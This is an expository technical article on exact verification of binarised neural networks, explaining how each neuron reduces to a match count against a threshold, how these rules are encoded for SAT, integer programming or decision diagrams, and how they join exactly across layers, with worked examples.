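# Verifying binarised neural networks by joining threshold descriptions of their neurons

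## What a binarised network is and what it means to verify one

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a neural network in which every weight and every signal between layers takes one of two values, usually −1 and +1. Verifying such a network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, or finding an input in that set for which the condition fails. Because there are only two values, each neuron does little more than count, and exact proofs that take a great deal of computation for ordinary networks become practical for at least some binarised ones.

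### From an ordinary network to a binarised one

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of neurons, with no loops. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The result goes to the neurons of the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

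The weights of an ordinary network are real numbers, typically in a 32-bit format. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, showed how to train networks whose weights and hidden activations are all −1 or +1. Their activation function is the sign function, which gives +1 for a sum of zero or more and −1 otherwise. During training they kept a real-valued copy of each weight, because training changes weights in steps far too small to register in a single bit, but they used only the sign of that copy in the network's calculations. The trained network keeps only these signs, and this is the network to be verified.

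*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual hidden block as a weighted sum, then batch normalisation, then the sign function. Batch normalisation takes the sum s and returns α(s − μ)/σ + γ, where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation measured in training, and α and γ are learned constants. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so normalisation and sign together amount to comparing s with a fixed threshold θ.

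A small example network has inputs x1, x2 and x3. Its hidden neurons h1, h2 and h3 have weights (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1) on the inputs. Its output neuron y has weights (+1, +1, −1) on the hidden neurons, and every threshold is 0. On the input (+1, +1, −1), the hidden sums are 1, −1 and −1, so the hidden neurons output +1, −1 and −1. The sum in y is then 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the network outputs +1.

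Real BNNs usually have inputs and outputs that are not two-valued. Pixels, for example, are numbers from 0 to 255. Courbariaux and colleagues split each 8-bit pixel into its bits and weighted the bits by powers of two. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, instead round each input to a multiple of a chosen step, which leaves a whole number for the verifier to handle. The last layer has no sign function because a classifier needs scores that it can rank.

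Conventions for the middle layers also vary. Some authors write activations as 0 and 1, which makes no substantive difference, and some allow weights of 0, meaning a missing connection. The similar term "binary neural network" can cause more confusion. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses it for networks with two-valued signals but real-valued weights. Their neurons are also threshold functions, but they do not simply count matches, so a size limit measured on one kind of network does not carry over to the other.

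### Why people build them, and why they suit exact analysis

Researchers first binarised networks to make them run faster and use less memory and energy. A weight stored in one bit instead of 32 needs a thirty-second of the memory, and Courbariaux and colleagues expected an even larger saving in energy, since fetching numbers from memory often uses more energy than doing arithmetic on them. The arithmetic is also simpler. The product of two values from {−1, +1} is +1 exactly when they are equal, so a chip can compare 32 inputs with 32 weights in one bitwise operation (XNOR, which tests bits for equality) and then count the matches. On a graphics processor, their digit classifier ran seven times faster this way than with an unoptimised routine, with no change in accuracy.

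The loss of precision reduced accuracy less than one might expect. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their best binarised network had an error rate of 0.96%, against 0.94% for a conventional one. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at 10.15% against 7.62% for the best conventional network in their comparison. These 2016 results explain the appeal of binarised networks for phones and embedded devices, where memory and power are limited. Narodytska and colleagues cite early embedded uses in image classification and object detection.

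Binarised networks are attractive for verification because they can be translated into logic. A network with n two-valued inputs has 2ⁿ possible inputs and assigns an output to each. If the output is a class, or a single bit as in the small example, the whole network can be written in terms of true and false, with +1 as true and −1 as false. This translation is exact, so anything proved about the logical description also holds for the network.

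The other advantage is that sums of −1s and +1s are whole numbers and come out the same in any order. Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the precision and the order of addition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verdict that is correct for a network in exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the same network on a real device. A binarised network avoids this problem if the device compares each whole-number sum with a stored threshold, because nothing is rounded. If the device still evaluates the batch normalisation formula in floating point, rounding could in principle put a sum very close to the boundary on the wrong side, so anyone who signs off a verification should find out which method the device uses.

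### The verification problem

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of methods for ordinary networks, give the problem a form that serves equally well for binarised ones. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

The set X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph in at most five pixels, and Y might contain every output that assigns the photograph's class. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is outside Y, and a single one refutes the property.

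Take the small network and the property "whenever at least two of the three inputs are +1, the output is +1". Four inputs belong to X:

| x1, x2, x3 | h1, h2, h3 | sum in y | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | 3 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last row is a counterexample, so the property is false. Someone who tested only the first three inputs would have seen the property hold each time.

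Testing can refute a property, but it proves one only if it covers the whole of X, and X is seldom small. With 30 two-valued inputs, a machine that tests a billion cases a second covers them all in about one second. With 100 inputs, it needs some forty trillion years. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, give the example of 1,000 inputs, which has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. A verifier therefore has to reason about large groups of cases at once. Even then, it is not guaranteed to finish quickly, because the problem is NP-complete. Cheng and colleagues proved this, and Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove it again by a different construction in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*.

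### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Jia and Rinard call a verifier exact if it is both sound and complete.

A safety argument requires soundness. Incompleteness is less serious, because at worst it leads to the answer "unknown". It usually comes from a shortcut, such as bounding one neuron at a time. Suppose a verifier that does this has to prove that the small network outputs +1 whenever x1 is +1. With x1 fixed and the other inputs free, the sums in h1 and h2 can each be anything from −1 to 3, and the sum in h3 anything from −3 to 1, so each hidden neuron could output +1 or −1. If the verifier ignores how the three neurons depend on the same inputs, y could also be +1 or −1, and the verifier has to answer "unknown". Yet the property is true,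 because the first three rows of the table cover three of the four cases, and the fourth input, (+1, −1, −1), also gives +1.

Papers differ in the details of how they define soundness and completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are correct. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program is complete if it searches for counterexamples for a while and answers "true" when it finds none, even though this proves nothing. A complete verifier with a one-hour limit can still run out of time and leave the query unresolved.

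### The tools in brief

Most exact methods for BNNs use one of a few general tools. The neuron h1 illustrates the input each tool takes. It outputs +1 exactly when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are +1.

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A literal is a variable or its negation, and literals joined by "or" form a clause. The condition for h1 is (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3), which has three clauses. A SAT solver takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. In verification, the formula describes the network together with a violation of the property. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that the property holds.

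An integer program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear inequalities, where some or all variables must be whole numbers. If 0 stands for −1 and 1 for +1, the neuron h1 can be written as the pair of inequalities 2·h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 2·h1 + 1. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, maximise the amount by which any wrong class's score exceeds the right one's. If that maximum is zero or less, no wrong class can score higher than the right one, and the property holds.

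A decision diagram is a branching graph that tests one variable at each node and ends in true or false. It is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) if every path tests the variables in the same order. A diagram for h1 can test x1 and then x2. If they agree, their common value is the answer, and if they differ, x3 determines the answer. Given a diagram for a whole network, many questions about the network can be answered in time proportional to the diagram's size, but the diagram may be enormous.

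### A short history

Exact verification of BNNs began in autumn 2017, when two groups published within weeks of each other. Narodytska and colleagues gave what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network and passed it to SAT solvers. Cheng and colleagues treated the network as a circuit and used methods from hardware verification. Work on decision diagrams followed, including that of Shi and colleagues and the counting framework *BDD4BNN* (2021). The networks were small. A slide deck by Narodytska, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, put the limits of the time at roughly 200,000 parameters for SAT solvers (and then only for very small changes to the input), 51,000 for approximate counting and 10,000 for compilation to diagrams. In 2020 Jia and Rinard built a SAT solver that handles a neuron's count directly instead of encoding it in clauses. Meanwhile,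 researchers used integer programming, first to attack networks and later, in work by Kim and Luedtke among others, to prove them robust. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added proofs that a separate program can check. Most recently, Baaj and Prade (2026), in *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference*, describe each neuron by a capacity, a set function that here specifies which sets of active inputs are enough to make the neuron fire. Rules can be read off this description, but the search for violations is left to the older tools.

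### The steps in order

Cheng and colleagues describe their procedure in six steps, from single neurons to the solver's answer. The following version also fits the other methods.

1. Take the trained network as the device runs it, with its weights, its batch normalisation constants and its treatment of inputs.
2. Rewrite every hidden neuron as a count of matching inputs against a threshold.
3. Join these descriptions layer by layer, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.
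4. State the property as a set of inputs and a condition on outputs, and write down what a violation would look like.
5. Choose a tool that suits the size of the network and the question: a decision diagram, a SAT solver or an integer program.
6. Run it. If it returns a counterexample, feed that input to the real network and confirm the failure. If it returns a proof, check the certificate with a separate program where the tool supplies one. A timeout establishes nothing either way.
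7. If one counterexample is too little to judge by, count how many inputs violate the property.

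## Write each neuron as a count against a threshold

A verifier can replace a hidden neuron's weights, bias and batch normalisation constants with a list of signs and a whole number, which is how many inputs must agree with their weights for the neuron to output +1. The algebra is short, but a sign or rounding step is easy to get wrong.

### Fold batch normalisation and sign into one threshold

Let s = w1x1 + … + wnxn be the weighted sum of the inputs, and let b be the bias. The neuron fires, meaning that it outputs +1, exactly when

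α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

The standard deviation σ is positive, so the sign of the scale factor α decides how to simplify this:

- If α > 0, the condition becomes s ≥ θ, where θ = μ − b − γσ/α.
- If α < 0, dividing by α reverses the inequality, so the neuron fires when s ≤ θ, with the same formula for θ. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives −s ≥ −θ. Since −s is the sum with every weight's sign changed, this is an ordinary neuron with weights −w1, …, −wn and threshold −θ.
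- If α = 0, the inputs have no effect. The neuron always outputs +1 if γ ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise.

Narodytska and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights (+1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. Its threshold is θ = −0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2/0.12, which is about −1.27. The weighted sum of the inputs can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron fires on every input except (−1, +1).

If α and γ both change sign, the normalised value does too, so the new neuron should fire only on (−1, +1). The formula still gives θ ≈ −1.27, but the condition becomes s ≤ −1.27, which holds only for that input, where s = −2. Narodytska and colleagues correctly round θ down for negative α, but they refer back to an inequality printed with "≥". Copying it literally gives s ≥ −2, which makes the neuron fire on all four inputs. *BDD4BNN* writes this case out in full, with every literal negated. Jia and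 Rinard leave the weights unchanged and switch the inequality to "≤".

The constants have to be the ones the deployed network uses. In code, σ is usually the square root of the variance plus a small number that prevents division by zero (0.00001 in Jia and Rinard's networks). Courbariaux and colleagues tried a form of batch normalisation that needs less computation because it rounds its scaling factors to powers of two. If the device uses this form, θ has to be calculated from the rounded factors.

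Hardware designers fold the constants into a threshold because it uses less hardware. *FINN* (Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes a framework for running binarised networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Evaluating batch normalisation and sign took 40 lookup tables (the chip's basic logic units), 55 one-bit registers and two arithmetic blocks, while a comparison with a stored threshold took six lookup tables. A device built this way runs the same rule that the verifier analyses.

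### Count the matches

An input matches if it has the same sign as its weight. Each match adds +1 to s, and each mismatch adds −1. If M of the n inputs match, then

s = M − (n − M) = 2M − n.

The condition s ≥ θ therefore becomes M ≥ (θ + n)/2. Since M is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up without changing the neuron:

the neuron fires exactly when M ≥ τ, where τ = ⌈(θ + n)/2⌉.

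The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". If τ ≤ 0, the neuron always fires, and if τ > n, it never does. In either case the neuron is constant, so the verifier can replace it with its value. Batch normalisation makes constant neurons less common. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) lists this among the reasons for placing batch normalisation before the sign function, whose output can change when a sum near zero shifts very slightly. Constant neurons can still occur, so the test is worth running on every neuron.

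In Narodytska and colleagues' example, τ = ⌈(−1.27 + 2)/2⌉ = 1, so the neuron fires when x1 = +1 or x2 = −1. Changing the signs of α and γ makes the weights (−1, +1) and the threshold 1.27. Then τ = ⌈1.63⌉ = 2, so the neuron fires only when both x1 = −1 and x2 = +1.

Because s moves in steps of two, many values of θ give the same neuron. With three inputs, for example, every θ above −1 and up to 1 gives τ = 2. An input with weight 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so the verifier drops it and sets n to the number of inputs that remain.

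The same rule covers convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides across an image. Where these weights extend past the edge of the image, the network fills the gap with padding. If the padding is 0 in a ±1 network, neurons at the edge have fewer effective inputs, so they need their own τ. Umuroglu and colleagues pad with −1 or +1 instead, because their hardware cannot represent 0. The padded positions then count as ordinary inputs with a fixed value.

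Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring sums, comes before batch normalisation in Courbariaux and colleagues' networks. The largest sum reaches θ exactly when at least one of the sums does, so Umuroglu and colleagues apply the threshold to each sum and join the results with "or". When α is negative, the largest sum must be at most θ, which requires every sum to be at most θ, so "or" becomes "and".

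### The running network as four rules

In the small network from the previous section, each of the four neurons has three inputs and θ = 0, so τ = ⌈3/2⌉ = 2.

| Neuron | Weights | Fires when at least two of these hold |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1, +1, +1 | x1 = +1, x2 = +1, x3 = +1 |
| h2 | +1, −1, +1 | x1 = +1, x2 = −1, x3 = +1 |
| h3 | −1, +1, +1 | x1 = −1, x2 = +1, x3 = +1 |
| y | +1, +1, −1 | h1 = +1, h2 = +1, h3 = −1 |

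The input (−1, +1, +1), which refuted the property in the previous section, gives two matches in h1, one in h2 and three in h3. The hidden outputs are therefore +1, −1 and +1. Only h1 matches its weight in y, so the network outputs −1, as before.

Solvers can accept these rules almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues illustrate their solver's input format with the constraint x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2 ↔ x4, where ¬x2 is 1 when x2 is false. If x4 is the neuron's output, this is the rule for h2.

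### The same neuron as a capacity

Baaj and Prade describe the neuron in terms from decision theory, where the usual task is to combine ratings on several criteria into one overall rating. A capacity μ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every set of criteria. It gives 0 to the empty set and 1 to the full set, and it never decreases when a set grows. (μ is also the standard letter for the mean in batch normalisation, which is unrelated.) Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral*, interpret μ(A) as how close satisfying the criteria in A comes to being sufficient.

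The Sugeno integral combines the ratings x1, …, xn with a capacity:

S(x) = the maximum, over all sets A, of min(μ(A), the smallest xi with i in A).

The result is high if every criterion in some important set has a high rating. Suppose a job candidate scores 0.7 for experience and 0.4 for languages, and the capacity is 0.5 for experience alone, 0.2 for languages alone and 1 for both. The three sets contribute min(0.5, 0.7) = 0.5, min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2 and min(1, 0.4) = 0.4, and the overall rating is the largest of these, 0.5. The calculation uses only comparisons.

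When every rating is 0 or 1, the integral simplifies to S(x) = μ(E), where E is the active set, meaning the criteria rated 1. If A contains anything outside E, its smallest rating is 0, so it contributes 0. If A lies inside E, it contributes μ(A). Since μ never decreases as a set grows, the largest contribution comes from E itself.

For a neuron, each input has a match bit, which is 1 if the input matches its weight and 0 otherwise. For a set A of inputs, let μ(A) be 1 if A has at least τ members and 0 otherwise. This is a capacity as long as τ lies between 1 and n, so constant neurons have to be handled beforehand. The active set consists of the M matching inputs, so the integral S is 1 exactly when M ≥ τ, and the neuron's output is 2S − 1. Baaj and Prade's main version uses a pair of 0/1 variables for each input instead of match bits (the polarised encoding), so that all the neurons in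 a layer can share the same variables.

A focal set is a set with a greater capacity than any of its proper subsets. For a neuron, the focal sets are the sets of exactly τ matching inputs, because removing any member leaves too few to reach the threshold. Each focal set can be read as an if–then rule.

Baaj and Prade's Example 1 has weights (+1, +1, −1, +1) and θ = 0, so τ = ⌈4/2⌉ = 2. The neuron fires if any of these six conditions holds:

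- x1 = +1 and x2 = +1
- x1 = +1 and x3 = −1
- x1 = +1 and x4 = +1
- x2 = +1 and x3 = −1
- x2 = +1 and x4 = +1
- x3 = −1 and x4 = +1

On the input (+1, −1, +1, −1), only x1 matches, so the sum is −2 and the neuron does not fire. Changing x2 to +1 raises the count to two and the sum to 0. The input now satisfies the first rule in the list, so the neuron fires.

### What the capacity form adds

The capacity form makes explicit the minimal sufficient conditions for a neuron to fire. The conjugate capacity gives the matching conditions for it not to fire. *On learning capacities of Sugeno integrals with systems of fuzzy relational equations* (Baaj, 2024) defines the conjugate capacity of a set A by taking the capacity of everything outside A and reversing the scale. For a neuron, this means that any n − τ + 1 mismatches are enough to keep it from firing, which in Example 1 is a mismatch on any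 three of the four inputs.

M and τ also give the smallest change that flips the neuron. If the neuron is not firing, τ − M mismatching inputs have to change. If it is firing, M − τ + 1 matching inputs have to change. In Example 1, changing x3 or x4 instead of x2 would also have worked.

Both kinds of explanation concern one neuron and its immediate inputs, so one change to the output neuron's inputs can require several changes to the network's input. In the running example, the input (−1, +1, +1) leaves y one match short of its threshold, and changing h3 from +1 to −1 would supply that match. The only network input that produces the resulting hidden outputs is (+1, +1, −1), which differs from the original in two places.

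The capacity describes the same function as M ≥ τ and gives a solver no extra information. Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier had already linked counting rules to Sugeno integrals, noting that a "k out of m" classifier is a special case of a thresholded Sugeno integral and that minimal sets act as rules. Baaj and Prade add the exact correspondence with binarised neurons, including their negative weights. They report no experiments, so the argument for using capacities in verification depends on the clarity of the description.

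Writing out the rules is practical only for small neurons. A neuron has as many focal sets as there are ways to choose τ inputs from n. With n = 100 and τ = 50, there are about 10²⁹ focal sets, whereas the threshold rule needs only 100 signs and the number 50. A decision diagram for the same neuron needs a few thousand nodes. With τ = 2 there would be 4,950 focal sets, but a threshold θ near zero puts τ near n/2, where the number of focal sets is largest. A verifier should therefore store the threshold rule and produce individual focal sets only when someone asks for an explanation.

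Baaj and Prade suggest that more general capacities could describe neurons whose inputs interact in more complex ways. Such neurons might not have an equally short description. As Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier point out, an unrestricted capacity needs a separate value for nearly every subset of its inputs, or about 10³⁰ values for 100 inputs.

### The first layer

A first-layer neuron also compares a weighted sum with a threshold. But if its inputs are pixel values, the sum is not a count of matches, so an encoding step has to come first.

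The simplest encoding makes every pixel black or white. Umuroglu and colleagues do this for handwritten digits, so each first-layer neuron has 28 × 28 = 784 two-valued inputs. The conversion discards information, and the verified network must include it as a step.

If the network splits each pixel into its eight bits instead, a match on the highest bit counts 128 times as much as a match on the lowest, so the neuron compares a weighted count with its threshold. Baaj and Prade show that a threshold on a sum with non-negative weights still defines a capacity. Its focal sets can have different sizes, because reaching the threshold may take only a few heavy bits or many light ones.

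Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a whole number of steps and write that number in unary, with one 0/1 variable for each step that the pixel may rise above its lowest permitted value. A pixel that can be 3, 4 or 5 steps needs two variables, set to 00, 10 or 11. Extra clauses rule out 01, so that each value has only one representation. Every variable has the same weight as its pixel, +1 or −1, so the neuron can still be written as a plain count.

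The number of variables needed to encode a pixel depends on how many values it can take. Jia and Rinard trained networks to be robust on MNIST using a step of 0.61 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which leaves only three levels. Kim and Luedtke need no such variables because they use an integer program, which can handle whole-number inputs directly. They write each input as a whole-number multiple of 1/q, so the first-layer sum moves in steps of 2/q instead of 2, and they adjust the rounding of the threshold to match.

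### The last layer and the comparison of two classes

A class's score in the last layer equals 2M − n + b by the same algebra as before, where M is the number of hidden outputs that match the class's weights and b is its bias. Baaj and Prade also express this score as a Sugeno integral, with the capacity of a set equal to its share of the n inputs. The integral is then M/n, which must be rescaled to give the score.

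Each comparison between two classes is again a threshold rule. Call the classes p and q, with weights pi and qi and biases bp and bq, and let hi be the hidden outputs. Class p scores at least as high as class q when

(p1 − q1)h1 + … + (pn − qn)hn ≥ bq − bp.

Wherever the two classes have the same weight, the difference is 0 and the hidden output drops out. Suppose they differ in d places. In each of them qi = −pi, so the difference is 2pi. Let m be the number of these places where hi matches pi. The left-hand side is then 2(2m − d), and the condition becomes

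m ≥ d/2 + (bq − bp)/4,

with the right-hand side rounded up. If the biases are equal, p scores at least as high as q when it matches at least half of the places where they differ.

Narodytska and colleagues give an example with weights (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) and biases −0.5 and 0.2. The weights differ in both places, so the bound is 1 + 0.7/4 = 1.175, which rounds up to 2. The first class therefore wins only when h1 = +1 and h2 = −1. We can treat the output neuron y in the running network the same way, as a comparison between a class with weights (+1, +1, −1) and one with the opposite weights and the same bias. These weights differ in all three places, and the first class needs two matches to win.

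A class is the prediction if it wins all its pairwise comparisons. With ten classes, that means nine rules for each class.

This result holds only if the last layer scales every class by the same factor. Courbariaux and colleagues also apply batch normalisation to that layer, which can scale each class differently. Equal weights then no longer cancel, and the comparison is no longer a plain count. Jia and Rinard avoid this by using one scale for the whole layer. This did not reduce accuracy in their CIFAR-10 test, which was 55.22% with the shared scale and 54.74% with separate ones. Removing batch normalisation from the last layer altogether lowered accuracy to 52.04%.

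### Common mistakes

The sign function gives +1 at zero, so a neuron whose sum exactly equals its threshold must fire. Umuroglu and colleagues define the function this way but print the comparison as a strict ">". In Example 1, a strict comparison would require three matches instead of two and change the output on six of the 16 inputs. With 100 inputs and θ = 0, it would change the output in about 8% of cases. The error would not show up in the running network, because three odd numbers cannot add up to zero. The same error can occur with a negative α if a program evaluates s ≥ θ and then negates the answer, which gives s < θ instead of s ≤ θ.

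The verifier must also break ties between classes the same way the deployed classifier does. *BDD4BNN* assumes that the class listed first wins a tie. A class listed later must therefore score strictly higher, so if d/2 + (bq − bp)/4 is a whole number, it needs one more match than that number.

Rounding τ to the nearest whole number, or cutting off the decimals as many programming languages do by default, can give the wrong neuron. In Narodytska and colleagues' first example, (θ + n)/2 is about 0.37. Either method turns this into 0, which makes the neuron constant. Rounding up is correct, but even that can fail if a floating-point error moves a value of exactly 2 to slightly above 2, which then becomes 3.

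A simple check is to evaluate the original batch normalisation formula on one input with τ matches and one with τ − 1. The neuron should fire only on the first. Running the check on the device itself also covers devices that still evaluate the formula in floating point. Rounding can make two different results equal, but it does not reverse their order, so these two cases determine the neuron's output for every other number of matches.

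The two conventions for activations are also easy to mix up. Jia and Rinard use activations of 0 and 1 with weights of −1 and +1, as do Yang and colleagues. The sum is then M minus the number of negative weights, instead of 2M − n. In the ±1 convention, h2, with weights (+1, −1, +1) and a threshold of 0, needs two matches and fires on four of the eight inputs. If a program reads the same weights and threshold in the 0/1 convention, h2 needs only one match and fires on seven. The correct conversion adds the sum of the weights to θ and halves the result. This gives h2 a threshold of 0.5, so it again needs two matches.

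## Join the neuron descriptions across layers

A verifier joins the threshold rules of successive layers by naming each neuron's output and using that name in the rules of the neurons that take it as input. Some of those neurons count a match when the earlier neuron fires and others when it does not, so the joined description needs a rule for each outcome.

### Two variables for every signal

The match bits from the previous section apply to only one neuron. In the running example, x2 = +1 is a match for h1 and h3 but a mismatch for h2. If every neuron had its own match bits, a layer of 100 neurons reading 784 inputs would need 78,400 bits.

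A single 0/1 variable per input, with 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, is enough for a solver because it can also use the variable's negation. A capacity needs more than this because it must never decrease when the active set grows. For example, the neuron h2 fires when x1 is the only input at +1, but stops firing when x2 joins the active set.

Baaj and Prade's polarised encoding avoids both problems:

1. Replace each signal xi with two variables. The variable xi⁺ is 1 when xi = +1, and xi⁻ is 1 when xi = −1, so exactly one of them is 1.
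2. Collect all variables that equal 1 in the active set E. With n signals, E contains n of the 2n variables.
3. For each neuron, list the variables that count as matches: xi⁺ where the weight is +1 and xi⁻ where it is −1. Call this list Λ.
4. Count the variables that are in both E and Λ. This is the match count M, and the neuron fires when M ≥ τ.

On the input (+1, −1, +1), for example, E is {x1⁺, x2⁻, x3⁺}. The list for h3 is {x1⁻, x2⁺, x3⁺}, which shares only x3⁺ with E. So M = 1, and h3 does not fire.

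Every neuron in the layer uses the same E, so 784 inputs need 1,568 variables however many neurons there are. A neuron's capacity μ is now defined on sets of these variables, with μ(A) = 1 if A contains at least τ members of Λ and μ(A) = 0 otherwise. Adding a variable to A cannot lower the count, so μ never decreases, whatever the signs of the weights.

The idea is older than its use for binarised networks, and SAT researchers call it the dual-rail encoding. *Bounds on the size of PC and URC formulas* (2020) uses a variant with one variable per literal and clauses that prevent the variables for a literal and its negation from both being 1. If both are 0, the value is still undetermined. *Backdoor Decomposable Monotone Circuits and their Propagation Complete Encodings* (2018) uses the encoding to simulate unit propagation, the step in which a solver derives forced values from the values it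 already has.

In circuit theory, *Notes on Hazard-Free Circuits* (Jukna, 2020) uses the same construction. It treats any circuit of "and" and "or" gates with negations only at its inputs as a monotone circuit on 2n variables, one for each of the n inputs and one for each of their negations. Joined neurons can be written in this form, so results about such circuits apply to them.

### The rule for a silent neuron

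A neuron is silent, meaning that it outputs −1, when M ≤ τ − 1. Each of its n inputs is either a match or a mismatch, so there are n − M mismatches, and the condition becomes

mismatches ≥ n − τ + 1.

This is another threshold rule, with the sign of every weight reversed and a threshold of n − τ + 1. *BDD4BNN* uses the same identity to rewrite "fewer than k literals are true" as "at least n − k + 1 negated literals are true". Solvers also use it. Yang and colleagues describe how a solver can set a neuron's output to false as soon as n − k + 1 of its literals are false, where k is the threshold.

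In the running network, h3 is silent when at least two of x1⁺, x2⁻ and x3⁻ hold. Here the firing and silent rules both require two inputs, but the required numbers usually differ. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs and τ = 30 needs 30 matches to fire and 71 mismatches to be silent.

The conjugate capacity from the previous section, μᶜ(A) = 1 − μ(everything outside A), gives the same rule. If A is the set of inactive variables, everything outside A is E, so μᶜ(A) = 1 − μ(E), which is 1 exactly when the neuron is silent. The inactive members of Λ are the mismatches, and μᶜ(A) is 1 when there are at least n − τ + 1 mismatches.

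To state this in terms of active variables, we swap xi⁺ and xi⁻ in every literal. Without the swap, the literals are wrong even though the threshold is right. For h3, the result would be "at least two of x1⁻, x2⁺ and x3⁺", which is the rule for firing.

### Why the joined rules are exact

Each hidden neuron h has two output variables, h⁺ and h⁻. The first is 1 when the firing rule holds, and the second is 1 when the silent rule holds. The next layer takes these variables as input, just as the first layer takes the encoded input.

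Induction on the layers shows that the result is exact. The input variables represent the input by definition. Suppose the variables of some layer represent that layer's true outputs. Then, for any neuron in the next layer, the number of variables in both E and Λ is the true match count M. If M ≥ τ, the neuron outputs +1, and the rules give h⁺ = 1 and h⁻ = 0. If M < τ, it outputs −1, and the rules give h⁺ = 0 and h⁻ = 1. The variables of the next layer therefore represent its true outputs too. By induction, this holds up to the last hidden layer. The class comparisons depend only on that layer, so the predicted class is also correct.

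The argument holds for any number of layers and involves no approximation. It requires every τ to be correct, including the treatment of ties, and exactly one variable in each pair to be 1.

An encoding that omits the second requirement can produce false counterexamples. Suppose a verifier for the network in the running example lets x1⁻, x2⁺, x2⁻ and x3⁺ all be 1. Then h1 matches on x2⁺ and x3⁺, and h2 matches on x2⁻ and x3⁺, so both fire, and so does y. The verifier would report a violation of the property "y is −1 whenever x1 is −1", even though the network satisfies it.

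Each rule must also work in both directions. If the encoding includes only the rule that two matches make h1 fire, a solver can still set h1 to +1 with one match or none. Narodytska and colleagues start from a pair of implications, one for each outcome. Jia and Rinard use a reified cardinality constraint, in which the output variable is true exactly when enough of the listed literals are true. This covers both directions, and the solver can represent h⁻ as "not h".

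### The running network in full

The eight inputs give the following outputs:

| x1, x2, x3 | h1, h2, h3 | Matches in y | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1, −1, −1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, −1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, +1 | 1 | −1 |
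| −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | 1 | −1 |

In every row, y equals x1, although each hidden neuron also depends on x2 and x3. For instance, changing x2 in the input (+1, +1, −1) flips both h1 and h2. The eight hidden patterns are all different, so the hidden layer preserves the whole input, and only the output neuron discards x2 and x3.

Substituting the rules into one another also describes y in terms of the inputs, without listing the inputs one by one. It uses the firing rules for y, h1 and h2 and the silent rule for h3:

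- y fires when at least two of h1⁺, h2⁺ and h3⁻ hold.
- h1⁺ holds when at least two of x1⁺, x2⁺ and x3⁺ hold.
- h2⁺ holds when at least two of x1⁺, x2⁻ and x3⁺ hold.
- h3⁻ holds when at least two of x1⁺, x2⁻ and x3⁻ hold.

There are three ways to choose two of the hidden conditions. Each of the chosen conditions has three focal sets, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. For example, {x1⁺, x3⁺} is a focal set for both h1⁺ and h2⁺, so it is enough to make y fire. After removing every combination that contains a smaller one, five composed focal sets remain:

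- {x1⁺, x3⁺}
- {x1⁺, x2⁻}
- {x1⁺, x2⁺, x3⁻}
- {x2⁺, x2⁻, x3⁺}
- {x2⁻, x3⁺, x3⁻}

The last two contain both variables of a pair, so no input satisfies them. The other three are consistent and together cover the four inputs with x1 = +1, but none of them is a minimal rule for the network, because x1⁺ alone is sufficient.

Substitution misses {x1⁺} because this set contains only one of the two literals that each hidden condition needs. Proving that x1⁺ is sufficient also requires knowing that x2 is either +1 or −1, which none of the four rules states.

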